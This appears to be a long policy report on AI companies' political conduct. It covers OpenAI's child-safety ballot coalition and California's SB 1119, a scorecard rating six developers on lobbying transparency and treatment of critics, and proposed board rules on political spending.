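The filing still did not meet the responsible standard, because the people who most needed the information had no reason to look for it. A state register helps someone who already suspects a hidden sponsor, but a child-safety group that receives an email about a measure "sponsored by Common Sense" sees the name of an organisation it knows and probably trusts. It then has to decide whether to lend its own reputation to the campaign. Legislators give weight to such endorsements because they assume the groups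 judged the campaign independently, and a group cannot judge it properly without knowing that a company the measure would regulate is funding it.

News coverage did not necessarily correct the impression. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes an NBC Bay Area report, describes OpenAI as joining forces with the coalition. OpenAI had sponsored the coalition from the start, but a reader of the summary would assume that it existed before OpenAI became involved.

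OpenAI could have fixed the problem by adding one sentence to each email, and it had less excuse than most companies for leaving that sentence out. O'Leary had defended the 2025 subpoenas as a way to make public who was funding advocacy groups, and in June 2026 OpenAI told other political groups not to engage in astroturfing. Based on the reported facts, its own coalition's recruiting was astroturfing. It was milder than the anonymous accounts run for Build American AI, because a real child-safety organisation backed the coalition and the name on file with the state was truthful.

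### From the ballot to SB 1119

The ballot measure never reached voters. Its backers needed 546,651 valid signatures and had expected to start collecting them in February. By 12 February, Fairplay (2026) and Encode had welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead and promised to fight any bill that copied the measure. The backers had only put the measure on hold and could have revived it, so in March EPIC and its allies asked for a full withdrawal.

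The work moved to the legislature, where Senator Steve Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assembly member Buffy Wicks wrote SB 1119. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as building on the initiative's framework, so the partnership contributed to the law. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The three legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

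SB 1119 restored much of what the merged measure had left out. Families can sue over failures in crisis referrals, parental notices, default protections and the prevention of harmful outputs. The June text was broader and would have let any child sue who suffered actual harm from a violation. The law is also less strict than AB 1064 on harmful outputs. It requires a company to take reasonable measures to prevent them, whereas the AB 1064 rule, the strictest that OpenAI had lobbied against, would have kept a chatbot away from children if it was foreseeably capable of producing them.

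In a letter to Newsom dated 28 August, OpenAI (2026) said it "strongly supports" SB 1119. O'Leary, who signed the letter, listed seven provisions the company backed, including audits and limits on targeted advertising. She did not mention families' right to sue. She presented the bill as building on safeguards OpenAI had "long supported", without acknowledging that the company had fought AB 1064.

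The change can reasonably be defended, because a company can sincerely oppose something close to a ban and still support safeguards. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 because it might cut off access, while O'Leary praised SB 1119 for combining protection with continued access for teenagers. Under the consistency test, however, this defence does not explain why OpenAI accepted in August the kind of lawsuit that its own measure had excluded in January.

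OpenAI still deserves credit for endorsing the bill. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed it unless legislators cut its compliance burdens. But the letter came in the last days of the session, after a unanimous Senate vote, so OpenAI took less political risk than when it endorsed Illinois's SB 315 while senators were still amending it.

### Four conditions for honest cooperation

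The California case suggests four conditions that make the honest cooperation criterion more specific:

1. The partner stays free to criticise the company.
2. The company discloses its money to everyone it recruits.
3. The company gives up something it had resisted.
4. Groups outside the agreement can still be heard.

An endorsement means little if the partner could not have refused it or cannot withdraw it. An assessor should look for payments from the company to the partner, contract terms that limit criticism, and examples of the partner disagreeing in public. The disclosure condition covers recruited groups as well as the main partner because recruits lend their names without seeing the negotiations. Some of the groups that the coalition approached apparently did not know whom they were dealing with, although Common Sense Media did.

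The condition about concessions distinguishes a compromise from a company's own proposal carrying a respected group's name. It should not count against a company that agreed with its partner from the start. Anthropic's $40 million went to Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards Anthropic already favours, so there may be nothing to concede. The disclosure condition does apply to Anthropic. The company did not at first disclose the limits on its first gift, which gave potential allies a false idea of how the money could be used.

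Being heard does not give every group a veto. Steyer was entitled to decide that a compromise now was better than a stronger bill that might never pass, and a partnership that needed every campaigner's approval would rarely produce anything. The problem with the January agreement was that it combined private negotiation with a two-thirds rule, so groups with no say in the text would have found it very hard to change afterwards. By contrast, a bill goes through hearings and amendments, and legislators can revise the resulting law by majority vote.

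The fight over AB 1064 involved no partnership, so the test does not apply to it. OpenAI was free to oppose the bill. The results for the later stages are as follows.

| Stage | Partner free to criticise | Money disclosed to recruits | Real concession | Outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, January 2026 | Unclear | No recruiting reported yet | Partly | No |
| Recruiting, February–March 2026 | Unclear | No, for several groups | Partly | Partly, once the measure was on hold |
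| Support for SB 1119, August 2026 | Yes | No new recruiting reported | Yes | Yes |

The best evidence of Common Sense Media's independence from OpenAI came after their agreement. By 1 July it was supporting SB 1119, which then gave families a broader right to sue than the final law does. The merged measure had given families no right to sue over its new duties. OpenAI had not yet publicly accepted such a right, so a partner under its control would have been unlikely to support the bill. Common Sense Media's independence in January is less clear because the joint announcement does not describe any terms beyond the measure itself.

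The groups left out in January eventually got a hearing. People from eight organisations signed the February letter to legislators. Four of those organisations, including CITED and Mothers Against Media Addiction, later supported SB 1119, and a fifth offered to support it if legislators strengthened it. Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, also supported the bill and asked for tougher terms.

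OpenAI's better score in August does not make up for its failure in February and March. The groups that withdrew had already lent their names to a campaign without knowing who was paying for it. Common Sense Media is partly responsible, because the February emails relied on its name. It could have made its continued support conditional on seeing the coalition's messages before they went out.

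## Rating the developers on one scorecard

Rating six developers on five criteria requires thirty scores, but the public record supports only eighteen. To avoid misleading readers, the scorecard has to show the twelve gaps as clearly as the scores.

### The scale

| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Contradicts itself on most major bills and explains nothing | Contradicts itself on at least one major bill without explanation | No clear contradiction, but some tension or change left partly unexplained | Positions match on several bills, with every change explained |
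| Disclosure of indirect spending | Hides or denies payments it made | Leaves out a main payment, or a link needed to understand one | Names its main recipients, but with smaller gaps | Lists every payment, including association dues spent on lobbying |
| Restraint toward critics | Sets out to silence critics | Burdens, exposes or discredits critics without good grounds | Does so once, then withdraws or corrects it | Answers weaker critics only with evidence and argument |
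| Honest cooperation | Runs or knowingly funds a fake citizens' campaign | Hides its role from some groups it recruits | Open about its role, but late or incomplete on the terms | Meets all four conditions for honest cooperation |
| Internal oversight | Nobody is answerable for political work | An executive is answerable, but there is no published policy | Published policy and board oversight of election spending | Board also oversees lobbying and associations, and publishes audits |

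Each score has a separate evidence rating. "Strong" means company documents, court records or official filings establish the main facts. "Fair" means named reporting or an outside assessment supports them. "Thin" means the score rests on a single report or very few acts. If the record has no act relevant to a criterion, the entry is "not enough evidence" (NE) and is left out of the average. A developer needs at least three scores to be ranked.

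The scores cover January 2025 to early December 2026, and older statements serve only as a baseline for judging consistency. Each act counts under only one criterion. The main table follows the attribution rule recommended for political money, which counts top executives' gifts as the company's own acts when the gifts go to groups that campaign mainly on AI.

Coarse scales like this are common. InfluenceMap's *Duke Energy Disclosure Scorecard* awards 0, 1 or 2 points on each of seven indicators of how the company reviews its climate lobbying. Duke scored 3 of 14 points in both 2023 and 2024. InfluenceMap separately checks whether a company's disclosures are accurate, which matters because a rating based only on what companies publish will reward a confident but incomplete account. The Good Lobby (2023) uses a finer checklist of 30 questions, but applies it to the texts of disclosure standards.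 There is too little public information about most AI developers to answer that many questions.

### What the CPA-Zicklin Index adds

The Center for Political Accountability's *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index of Corporate Political Disclosure and Accountability* (2025) is the best outside evidence on disclosure and oversight at the three developers that have long been publicly traded. Alphabet and Meta each score 97.1% (68 of 70 points) and Microsoft scores 85.7% (60 points), compared with an S&P 500 average of 60.4%.

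These scores reflect what a company's website discloses about its election spending and the oversight of that spending, not how much it spends, so Meta can match Alphabet despite putting $65 million into its own committees. A company that restricts payments to trade associations and 501(c)(4)s automatically gets full credit for board review of those payments. The index came out in November 2025, so it doesn't cover what the companies did in the 2026 elections.

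OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have no score because they were still private when the index chose its companies. Anthropic and SpaceX (xAI's parent) could appear in a later edition if they join the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000. Meanwhile, anyone could use the index's 24 questions to assess the three companies' websites. An assessor should not infer a score from a related company. For example, Tesla's scores of zero in 2024 and 2025 are not evidence about xAI, even though Musk runs both companies.

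The index leaves out lobbying, so a high score is little evidence of how a developer lobbies. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Opaque lobbying by companies with revenue of almost half of global GDP* found that most of the world's 2,000 most influential companies are not open about their political strategies or spending. Alberto Alemanno, the law professor who founded The Good Lobby, told Fortune (2023) that ratings without lobbying data risk giving a false image of a company. No developer therefore gets a 3 for disclosure based on the index alone.

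### The scores

One entry below draws on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies.

| Criterion | Developer | Score | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | OpenAI | 1 | Strong | It sought an exemption from SB 53's central duties and later denied having opposed the bill. |
| | Anthropic | 2 | Strong | Its requests fit its statements on several bills, but it now wants enforcement it resisted in 2024 and has not acknowledged the shift. |
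| | Google | 2 | Thin | Its open preference for federal rules fits its associations' opposition to state bills. |
| | Meta | 1 | Thin | It reportedly lobbied against SB 53, then praised the law without explaining the change. |
| | Microsoft | 2 | Thin | It reportedly backed a ban on state AI laws without saying how this served its call for a federal licensing agency. |
| | xAI | 2 | Thin | Its suit against a training-data law contradicts nothing it has said, but it has taken no public stance on the state safety laws. |
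| Disclosure | OpenAI | 1 | Strong | Its statement on Leading the Future left out its policy chief's role in setting up the group. |
| | Anthropic | 2 | Strong | It announced its $40 million to Public First Action, but a $250,000 gift to Republican attorneys general emerged from tax filings. |
| | Google | 2 | Fair | It scores 97.1% on the CPA-Zicklin Index, which does not cover lobbying through associations. |
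| | Meta | 2 | Fair | It scores 97.1% and appears by name in filings, but it left others to discover some of its committees. |
| | Microsoft | 2 | Fair | It scores 85.7%, with the same gap on lobbying. |
| | xAI | NE | – | One $25,000 gift to an attorneys general association is too little to judge. |
| Restraint | OpenAI | 1 | Strong | Its subpoenas placed an unjustified burden on several nonprofits, but the record does not prove that it meant to silence them. |
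| | Meta | 1 | Thin | The Future of Life Institute's reviewers fault it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing other dissent. |
| | Anthropic | NE | – | No documented dispute with a weaker critic puts its restraint to the test. |
| | xAI | NE | – | X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate came before X and xAI merged. |
| | Google, Microsoft | NE | – | Reporters have examined their dealings with critics far less closely than OpenAI's. |
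| Cooperation | OpenAI | 1 | Fair | Its child-safety coalition recruited groups without telling some of them who was paying. |
| | Anthropic | 2 | Fair | It was open about funding Public First Action but took two months to disclose the limits on the money. |
| | Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | NE | – | The record describes no campaign that they ran with an advocacy group. |
| Oversight | Google | 2 | Fair | It lost only two of the index's 70 points, which cover board oversight. |
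| | Meta | 2 | Fair | It lost the same two points. |
| | Microsoft | 2 | Fair | It is in the index's top tier, though it lost ten points. |
| | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | NE | – | The index did not cover them. |

Meta's score for restraint is the least certain. A former employee who signs a non-disparagement agreement has agreed to limit what they say, which Encode and The Midas Project never did, so enforcing that agreement is easier to defend than subpoenaing an outside critic. The same reviewers mention retaliation complaints at Google DeepMind, but these are only allegations, so Google gets no score. xAI's score depends heavily on the period assessed. It would be 0 if an assessor counted X's earlier lawsuit, which a judge found was about punishing speech.

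### The arithmetic

The plain average is the sum of a developer's scores divided by the number of criteria scored. For Meta this is (1 + 2 + 1 + 2) ÷ 4 = 1.50. The second average counts restraint twice, which gives Meta (1 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 2) ÷ 5 = 1.40. The "company only" column leaves out what executives do with their own money and time. This raises OpenAI's disclosure score from 1 to 2, because the company's own main payment went to the child-safety coalition, whose state filing named OpenAI as a sponsor. No other score changes. The last column shows the result with every NE counted as 0 and then with every NE counted as 3.

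| Developer | Scores, in the order above | Plain average | Restraint counted twice | Company only | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2, 2, NE, 2, NE | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.2–2.4 |
| Google | 2, 2, NE, NE, 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.2–2.4 |
| Microsoft | 2, 2, NE, NE, 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.2–2.4 |
| Meta | 1, 2, 1, NE, 2 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.2–1.8 |
| OpenAI | 1, 1, 1, 1, NE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.8–1.4 |
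| xAI | 2, NE, NE, NE, NE | Not ranked | Not ranked | Not ranked | 0.4–2.8 |

OpenAI's place below Anthropic is the firmest result. Both companies have scores on three of the criteria, and Anthropic is a point ahead on each. If someone found that Anthropic had set out to silence a critic, its restraint score would fall to 0. Even with that score counted twice, Anthropic would average 1.2, still above OpenAI's 1.0. The two would tie only if the assessor also ignored executives, which would raise OpenAI's double-weighted average to 1.2.

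Meta's lead over OpenAI is much weaker. On the three criteria they share, Meta is ahead only on disclosure, and that lead disappears under the company-only rule. The rest of the gap comes from OpenAI's low score for cooperation and Meta's decent score for oversight, criteria on which the other company has no score. Removing the thin evidence, by contrast, raises Meta to 2.00, level with the leaders.

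The three-way tie at the top does not show that the three companies behave equally well. Two of Google's three scores and two of Microsoft's are based on the CPA-Zicklin Index, which covers published policies, while Anthropic's scores are based on what it did in particular disputes. Averaging the scores also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, which few people would accept for restraint.

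### Errors to guard against

Reporters have written most about OpenAI, and it is the only ranked developer with a score on all the criteria that depend on investigation. Yet it spent $1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, the least of the five ranked developers, while Alphabet spent $4.1 million and Microsoft $2.6 million, according to Tech Oversight. If reporters had studied Microsoft as closely, it might have done better or worse than 2.00. There is some reason to expect worse, because companies active in elections usually engage in less visible kinds of influence too, as the Harvard law professor John Coates notes in a foreword to the CPA-Zicklin Index. A missing score is therefore no reason to presume good conduct.

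Ratings can also repeat mistakes from the press. In February 2026, Sludge (2026) described Anthropic as bankrolling a super PAC. Many outlets made the same error before the company disclosed that its gift could not be used in federal elections. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June, well after that disclosure, but its entry on the donation still mentions the recipient's plan to back 30 to 50 candidates and omits the restriction.

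Large firms can leave unpopular lobbying to trade associations. The same evidence sheet records Google's opposition to SB 53 through TechNet and to SB 315 through the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). An assessor who counted only Google's own letters would find little to score. InfluenceMap addresses this by weighting each association relationship and limiting how much a small number of them can affect a company's grade. The weighting requires information on how close each company is to its associations, which is hard to get for AI developers.

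A single number can also hide changes over time. OpenAI behaved better in the second half of 2026, when it explained most of its new positions and backed SB 1119. Scored on those months alone, it would get 2 for consistency and 3 for cooperation, and with its other two scores unchanged, its average would be 1.75, above Meta's. Rating methods change too. The Good Lobby (2024) raised its score for the World Benchmarking Alliance's framework from 76 to 87, partly because the alliance had updated its scoring guidelines. Assessors should date every score and keep the old ones.

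People tend to forgive companies that share their view of regulation, whether they favour or oppose it. An assessor can test for this bias by imagining that the company had used the same methods to get the opposite result. If the score would change, it measures the assessor's agreement with the policy.

### How the Future of Life Institute rates policy engagement

The closest published rating is the "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations" indicator in the Future of Life Institute's index, which was called *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* in 2025. The institute's staff list what each company did on particular bills. Panel members then give one grade for a whole group of ten indicators on information sharing and public messaging, weighting them as they see fit. The 2026 grades for the group were B+ for Anthropic, B− for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta and D for xAI. The index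 does not cover Microsoft.

These grades put OpenAI well above Meta, the reverse of their order on this report's scorecard. The order differs partly because the other nine indicators cover matters such as whether a company publishes its models' instructions and whether it answered the institute's survey. None of the ten measures how a company treats its critics.

The grading scale also differs in principle because it does not separate a company's conduct from the policies it supports. To earn an A, a company "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards", while an F is for messaging that "actively undermines safety regulation". A developer that openly and honestly opposed the Illinois audit rule would lose marks. The scale is a reasonable way to measure support for safety rules, which is what the institute wants to know.

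The two methods use much of the same evidence on consistency. The reviewers criticise OpenAI for changing sides in Illinois within a month, and they advise both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments. They also see a gap between the public warnings of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, and Google's political conduct. Google keeps its 2 for consistency because a warning about AI does not commit a company to any particular state bill. A reader who thinks Hassabis's warnings commit Google to more could give it a 1, which would lower its average to 1.67, behind Anthropic and Microsoft.

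The evidence sheet has gaps that favour different companies. It records "no public stance" by OpenAI on SB 53, although the reviewers' own summary says OpenAI opposed the bill. It lists Anthropic's position on the RAISE Act as "N/A", although co-founder Jack Clark publicly criticised the bill in June 2025.

There is also a possible conflict of interest. Encode's president, Sneha Revanur, is one of the seven panel members, and OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and the Future of Life Institute in 2025. The institute says it chose panel members for their expertise and lack of conflicts. OpenAI's B−, the same grade as Google DeepMind's, does not suggest hostility. But the institute keeps each member's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the dispute influenced any of them.

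## Writing the standard into a company's own rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have no oversight score because no outside body has assessed how their boards supervise political work. Any of them could start to fill that gap by adopting and publishing written rules. They could build on the Center for Political Accountability's Model Code, which the Center reissued in October 2025 as a "Framework" with almost the same 12 provisions. The only substantive change is that directors now consider the broader "impact" of political spending instead of its "harm", the word used in the 2020 version.

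The Framework covers company money spent on elections. It has no provision on lawsuits against critics or coalition emails, and on staff giving it only bars the company from reimbursing or coercing donations. A developer therefore needs further rules. Its board could adopt the six below, adjusting the dollar figures and deadlines.

1. **Spending.** Independent directors approve the yearly political budget and any single payment above $1 million. The company publishes payments of that size within 30 days and a complete list every year, with any restrictions on how recipients may use the money.
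2. **Executives' gifts.** Top executives and directors tell the board before giving more than $100,000 to a group that campaigns mainly on AI. The company publishes the gift separately from its own spending and says where it disagrees with the group.
3. **Legal demands.** Nobody serves a legal demand on a nonprofit or its staff until the general counsel and an independent director have approved it in writing.
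4. **Labels.** Every message from a coalition that the company funds names the company as a funder.
5. **Trade associations.** The board compares each association's positions with the company's own once a year and publishes the differences. Staff also check whenever the company takes a position on a bill.
6. **Corrections.** When the company learns of a seriously misleading report about its political money or positions, it publishes a correction within five working days, even if the error flatters it.

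### Spending and trade associations

Under the Framework, an officer approves each payment in writing and the board receives regular reports. That suits a company that makes many small gifts, but AI developers have made a few very large ones, such as Anthropic's two payments of $20 million and Meta's $65 million. Directors should vote on payments this large before the company makes them.

A $1 million threshold would miss the gifts to the attorneys general associations, whose main fault was their timing. The Framework already forbids any contribution that has the appearance of a "quid pro quo", and a developer can make that rule more precise by barring gifts to such an association while one of its members is investigating the company, fighting it in court or reviewing one of its transactions. The company would lose little except access it should not be buying, even if the rule amounts to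 a permanent ban because some attorney general is always investigating it.

The Framework's disclosure rule also has a gap, because it covers payments to tax-exempt groups only if they will use the money for "political expenditures". Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in two gifts and barred the group from spending it on elections, so Anthropic could arguably have kept both gifts private and still complied. A developer's rule should cover payments to any group that campaigns on AI policy, whether or not the group takes part in elections.

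Boards should also ask recipients to report how they used the money. The Framework requires this, and a model shareholder resolution from the Center for Political Accountability (2023) goes further, asking that companies post the reports online and have a chance to object to how a group uses their money. A public report of this kind from Public First Action would let outsiders see whether the group followed Anthropic's restriction.

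The main objection to publication is the risk of retaliation, which Anthropic evidently takes seriously. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". A board that shares this worry can choose to give less. Delaying publication is a poor compromise, because a list published the following spring comes too late for people voting in a June primary.

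Reviews of trade associations have a timing problem too. Under the Framework, senior management and the full board should check once a year whether the groups a company funds conflict with its values. A state legislature can pass a bill in a few months, so a yearly review may find the conflict only after the vote. Staff therefore need to check again each time the company endorses or opposes a bill. Some policy chiefs will say that publishing disagreements reduces their influence inside the association. They can raise the matter privately first, as long as legislators learn of the disagreement before the vote.

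### Executives' gifts

When a top executive wants to fund a group that campaigns on how the company is regulated, the board can stay out of the matter, ask to be notified, require permission, or forbid such gifts.

OpenAI's June statement said that employees may donate to political groups or advise them, and that they then speak only for themselves. This respects an executive's rights as a citizen, but outsiders do not separate the citizen from the executive so neatly. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, pointed out that Greg Brockman had signed President Trump's voluntary safety agreement on OpenAI's behalf, while Leading the Future, a group he had helped fund, was backing candidates opposed to restrictions on AI. That report appeared in October, more than four months after OpenAI's statement, and Brockman's role in the company had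 meanwhile grown. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described him as more involved at every level.

Bruce Freed, the president of the Center for Political Accountability, said that executives' political gifts "can pose a serious risk to a company" (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). He thinks boards should weigh the damage to the company's reputation when an executive's giving overlaps with its regulatory interests.

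Requiring executives to get permission for political gifts, or forbidding the gifts, would go too far. Executives keep the right to take part in politics when they accept a senior job, and a board that could veto gifts would tend to approve the ones that helped the company. California law also bars employers from making rules that control or direct their employees' political activities, which probably rules out a veto at developers based there. Even a rule that only requires notice needs a lawyer's advice, and a board may prefer to have executives agree to it voluntarily.

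Notice is the best of the four options because colleagues can argue with the executive before the money goes out, but the executive still makes the decision. The company then says where it disagrees with the group. If OpenAI had followed this rule when the Brockmans made their gift in September 2025, it would have had to explain its differences with Leading the Future more than eight months before it did.

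The objection that notice invades privacy is weak for super PAC gifts, which are public anyway, and stronger for gifts to a 501(c)(4), which usually are not. But an executive who secretly funds a campaign about the company's own regulation exposes colleagues to a risk they don't know about.

The rule should depend on rank as well as amount. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer at OpenAI, gave at least $428,000 to two super PACs and three candidates who favour stricter AI rules, according to Fearn. A notice rule for all staff would give management a list of employees who fund the other side. The $100,000 threshold exempts ordinary giving. Gizmodo found that most OpenAI executives who gave in a single year gave a few thousand dollars, and that Sam Altman's largest gift was $7,000.

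The same rule should apply to directors. Marc Andreessen, another of Leading the Future's largest donors, won re-election to Meta's board in 2026. A director who has given that much money to one side of AI politics should not sit on the committee that approves the company's political spending.

Executives can give political groups advice as well as money. When a policy chief advises on setting up a political group, as Chris Lehane did, the advice comes from the person whose job is to decide what the company wants from government. The company should publicly disclose any such role, even an unpaid one.

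### Legal demands, labels and corrections

Requiring one senior executive's approval might not have stopped OpenAI's subpoenas, since its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, publicly defended them. The second signature should therefore come from someone who runs neither the lawsuit nor the company's lobbying. The lawyers would give that person a short memo answering the five questions about relevance, breadth, alternatives, cost and policy work.

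A two-day limit on the review deals with litigators' likely objection that courts set tight deadlines. They will also object that a director is not qualified to judge what a case needs, but the director only has to ask why a request about Elon Musk's money also demands every document about a state bill. The company could still send a narrow request to a nonprofit that really was acting for a rival, so the rule would not protect such a group. The board should also decide in advance whether to pay small recipients' reasonable legal costs.

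In a coalition email, the label saying who paid for it should appear in the first lines, since a recipient deciding whether to join may never open the website. Vendors should follow the same rule and give the company a list of every account they run for it. The usual objection to labeling is that some people will dismiss a good proposal because of who paid for it, but they are entitled to do so. OpenAI's child-safety coalition lost at least two groups after they had joined, which probably harmed it more than if they had declined at the start.

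Corrections matter because errors about political money persist. In October 2026, six months after Anthropic disclosed the restriction on its gift, Rozen's report for Reuters still wrongly called Public First Action a political action committee. A company cannot correct everything written about it, and trying to would look like harassing reporters. It can keep one public page on its political money, correct reporting errors there, and tell the outlet. Correcting a mistake that helps the company is harder. Under a rule with a deadline, Anthropic would have corrected the reports of its supposed election spending within days instead of two months.

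### What has moved companies so far

The best-documented pressure on a developer's politics has come from its own staff. In May 2026, OpenAI employees pressed Lehane at a tense meeting to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future, one of them told Transformer. On 1 June the company published its statement distancing itself from the group. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Kwon gave staff a preview that day.

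Those events are documented, but the link between them is an inference. The inference is strong because the statement supplied what staff had asked for. However, reporters were asking Lehane about the group in the same weeks, so OpenAI may also have been responding to them.

Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He added that the couple "have no plans to donate more at this time". Stan quotes the message from The New York Times, which obtained it. Brockman mentioned employees' unease and the donations together, but he did not say the unease was why he was holding back the second $25 million.

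Leading the Future told the Times in February that it expected the second gift in the first quarter, so the payment was already late when staff confronted Lehane in May. Brockman said that month that he did not agree with all of the group's spending. Staff pressure may well have turned a delay into a decision not to pay. Lovely's title goes further. So does the Guardrails Alliance, which says that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI caused the reversal, but it is a super PAC formed to oppose Leading the Future and has an obvious interest in saying so.

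Employees' gifts to the alliance are an unlikely cause, because it launched on 18 June, a week after Brockman's message. *a $5M tech-worker PAC vs Big Tech* (2026) put the alliance's initial funds at about $5 million, although the alliance reported only $741,778 in receipts to the end of June. Fearn reports that seven OpenAI employees gave it more than $215,000, of which $200,000 came from Cerón Uribe. These gifts are better evidence of how strongly a few researchers felt than of opinion across the company. However, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports a broader pattern of OpenAI workers giving to the side that Anthropic favours. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, praised the June statement but still gave the alliance $5,000.

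Staff objections do not always change what a company does. OpenAI kept defending its subpoenas after Joshua Achiam criticised them. Pressure from employees also usually comes after the company has spent the money or served the subpoena, while a written rule can apply beforehand.

### What a listing adds and founder control takes away

Shareholders of a listed company can propose that it report on its lobbying. In 2025, Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal for a report on whether the company's lobbying matched its child safety policies. The proposal received about 5% support, with 655 million votes for and 11.8 billion against, according to the vote count published by Equibles.

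The founders' voting power explains only part of that defeat. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, puts that power at 52.9% at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta. If Alphabet's founders held a similar share of the votes in 2025 and opposed the proposal, only about one in eight of the votes cast by other shareholders supported it.

Founder control did decide the votes on the voting structure itself. A 2026 proposal to give every Meta share one vote received 26.5% of the vote. Excluding Mark Zuckerberg's shares, support was 85.2%, according to *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter's recount. A similar proposal at Alphabet received 31.2%, and Glass Lewis says most independent shareholders backed it. None of the ten shareholder proposals on Meta's 2026 ballot concerned lobbying or political spending, despite the company's spending through its own committees.

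Proposals may also fail to reach a vote. For the 2026 season, the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped reviewing most companies' requests to exclude them. Glass Lewis found that none of the seven proposals Amazon sought to exclude that year went to a vote, compared with four of the twelve it had challenged in 2025.

Anthropic's new public shareholders have even less power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company owned by the seven co-founders a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Public investors generally cannot change an outcome "regardless of how they vote", according to the passage quoted in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The one exception is when most of the founders cannot agree, in which case the votes from their share are split in the same proportions as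 the public's votes.

A shareholder proposal that loses can still embarrass a board, and investors can ask for a lobbying report in private. But Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is best placed to press for these rules at the company, because its financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The directors it elects could still propose all six rules at their next meeting, without waiting for a shareholder to file a proposal.

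## Does political hardball predict conduct on safety?

Better rules could improve a company's political conduct without making its models safer. Many critics still treat political conduct as a guide to safety, reasoning that a company that bullies small nonprofits will also cut corners on testing. Safety conduct means what a developer does about its models' risks, such as testing the models, keeping its safety commitments, reporting incidents and delaying releases. If political hardball predicted safety conduct, outsiders would have a useful early warning, because subpoenas and campaign money often become public before anything that happens inside a research lab.

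### Four explanations and what each predicts

| Explanation | Expected pattern across companies | Expected pattern over time |
|---|---|---|
| Shared culture: the same leaders set the tone for politics and research | Companies that play rough in politics are less careful about safety | Both change when the leaders or their priorities change |
| Separate departments: policy staff and researchers act independently | No pattern | Either can change without the other |
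| Cover: good politics protects a company from scrutiny of its safety work | Companies with good politics are no safer than others, or are less safe | Safety weakens while the political reputation stays good |
| Competitive pressure: the race to release models worsens both | Little pattern, since every company is in the race | Both get worse at most companies at about the same time |

Most people who infer a company's safety conduct from its political conduct assume that a shared culture shapes both. This is plausible because a few executives make the final decisions in both areas. At OpenAI, the chief strategy officer defended the subpoenas, and the Future of Life Institute notes that the company's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI's researchers have publicly criticised its politics, which suggests that views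 differ between departments.

The explanations are compatible. For example, competitive pressure might push every developer in the same direction, while culture determines how far each one goes.

### What research on other industries found

The closest evidence comes from studies of whether political influence helps companies escape enforcement. Yu and Yu (2011), in *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection*, compared US companies' lobbying spending from 1998 to 2004 with the large frauds that came to light in those years. Fraudulent companies that lobbied evaded detection for 117 days longer on average than those that did not, and regulators were 38% less likely to detect them. Fraudulent companies spent 77% more on lobbying than honest ones, and 29% more during the fraud than at other times. The 29% figure is the most informative because it comes from comparing each company with itself, which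 rules out many differences between companies.

The study leaves out undiscovered frauds. It also measures how much companies lobbied, while hardball is about how they behave. The finding about delay applies better to AI developers. In 2026 OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 Sol in less than five months, so a 117-day delay could let a developer release a new generation of models before anyone noticed a problem with the old one.

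*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) compared worker deaths at Chinese companies with and without political connections. Workers at connected companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at unconnected ones, and the pattern held when the study followed the same company over time. In years without a fatal accident, connected companies received fewer reports of major safety violations. The link between connections and deaths was weaker in provinces where safety officials had to meet safety targets to win promotion. Fisman and Wang concluded that connections probably let companies avoid the cost of complying with safety rules.

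Workplace safety is closer to AI safety than fraud is, but the setting is very different. Chinese safety inspectors already had detailed rules to enforce, while the first US law on frontier safety took effect only in January 2026. Workplace deaths are also frequent enough to count, but nobody can compare developers by the number of AI catastrophes they have caused. The effect of officials' incentives is the finding most likely to apply to AI, and it is a reason to worry about developers' gifts to the attorneys general associations.

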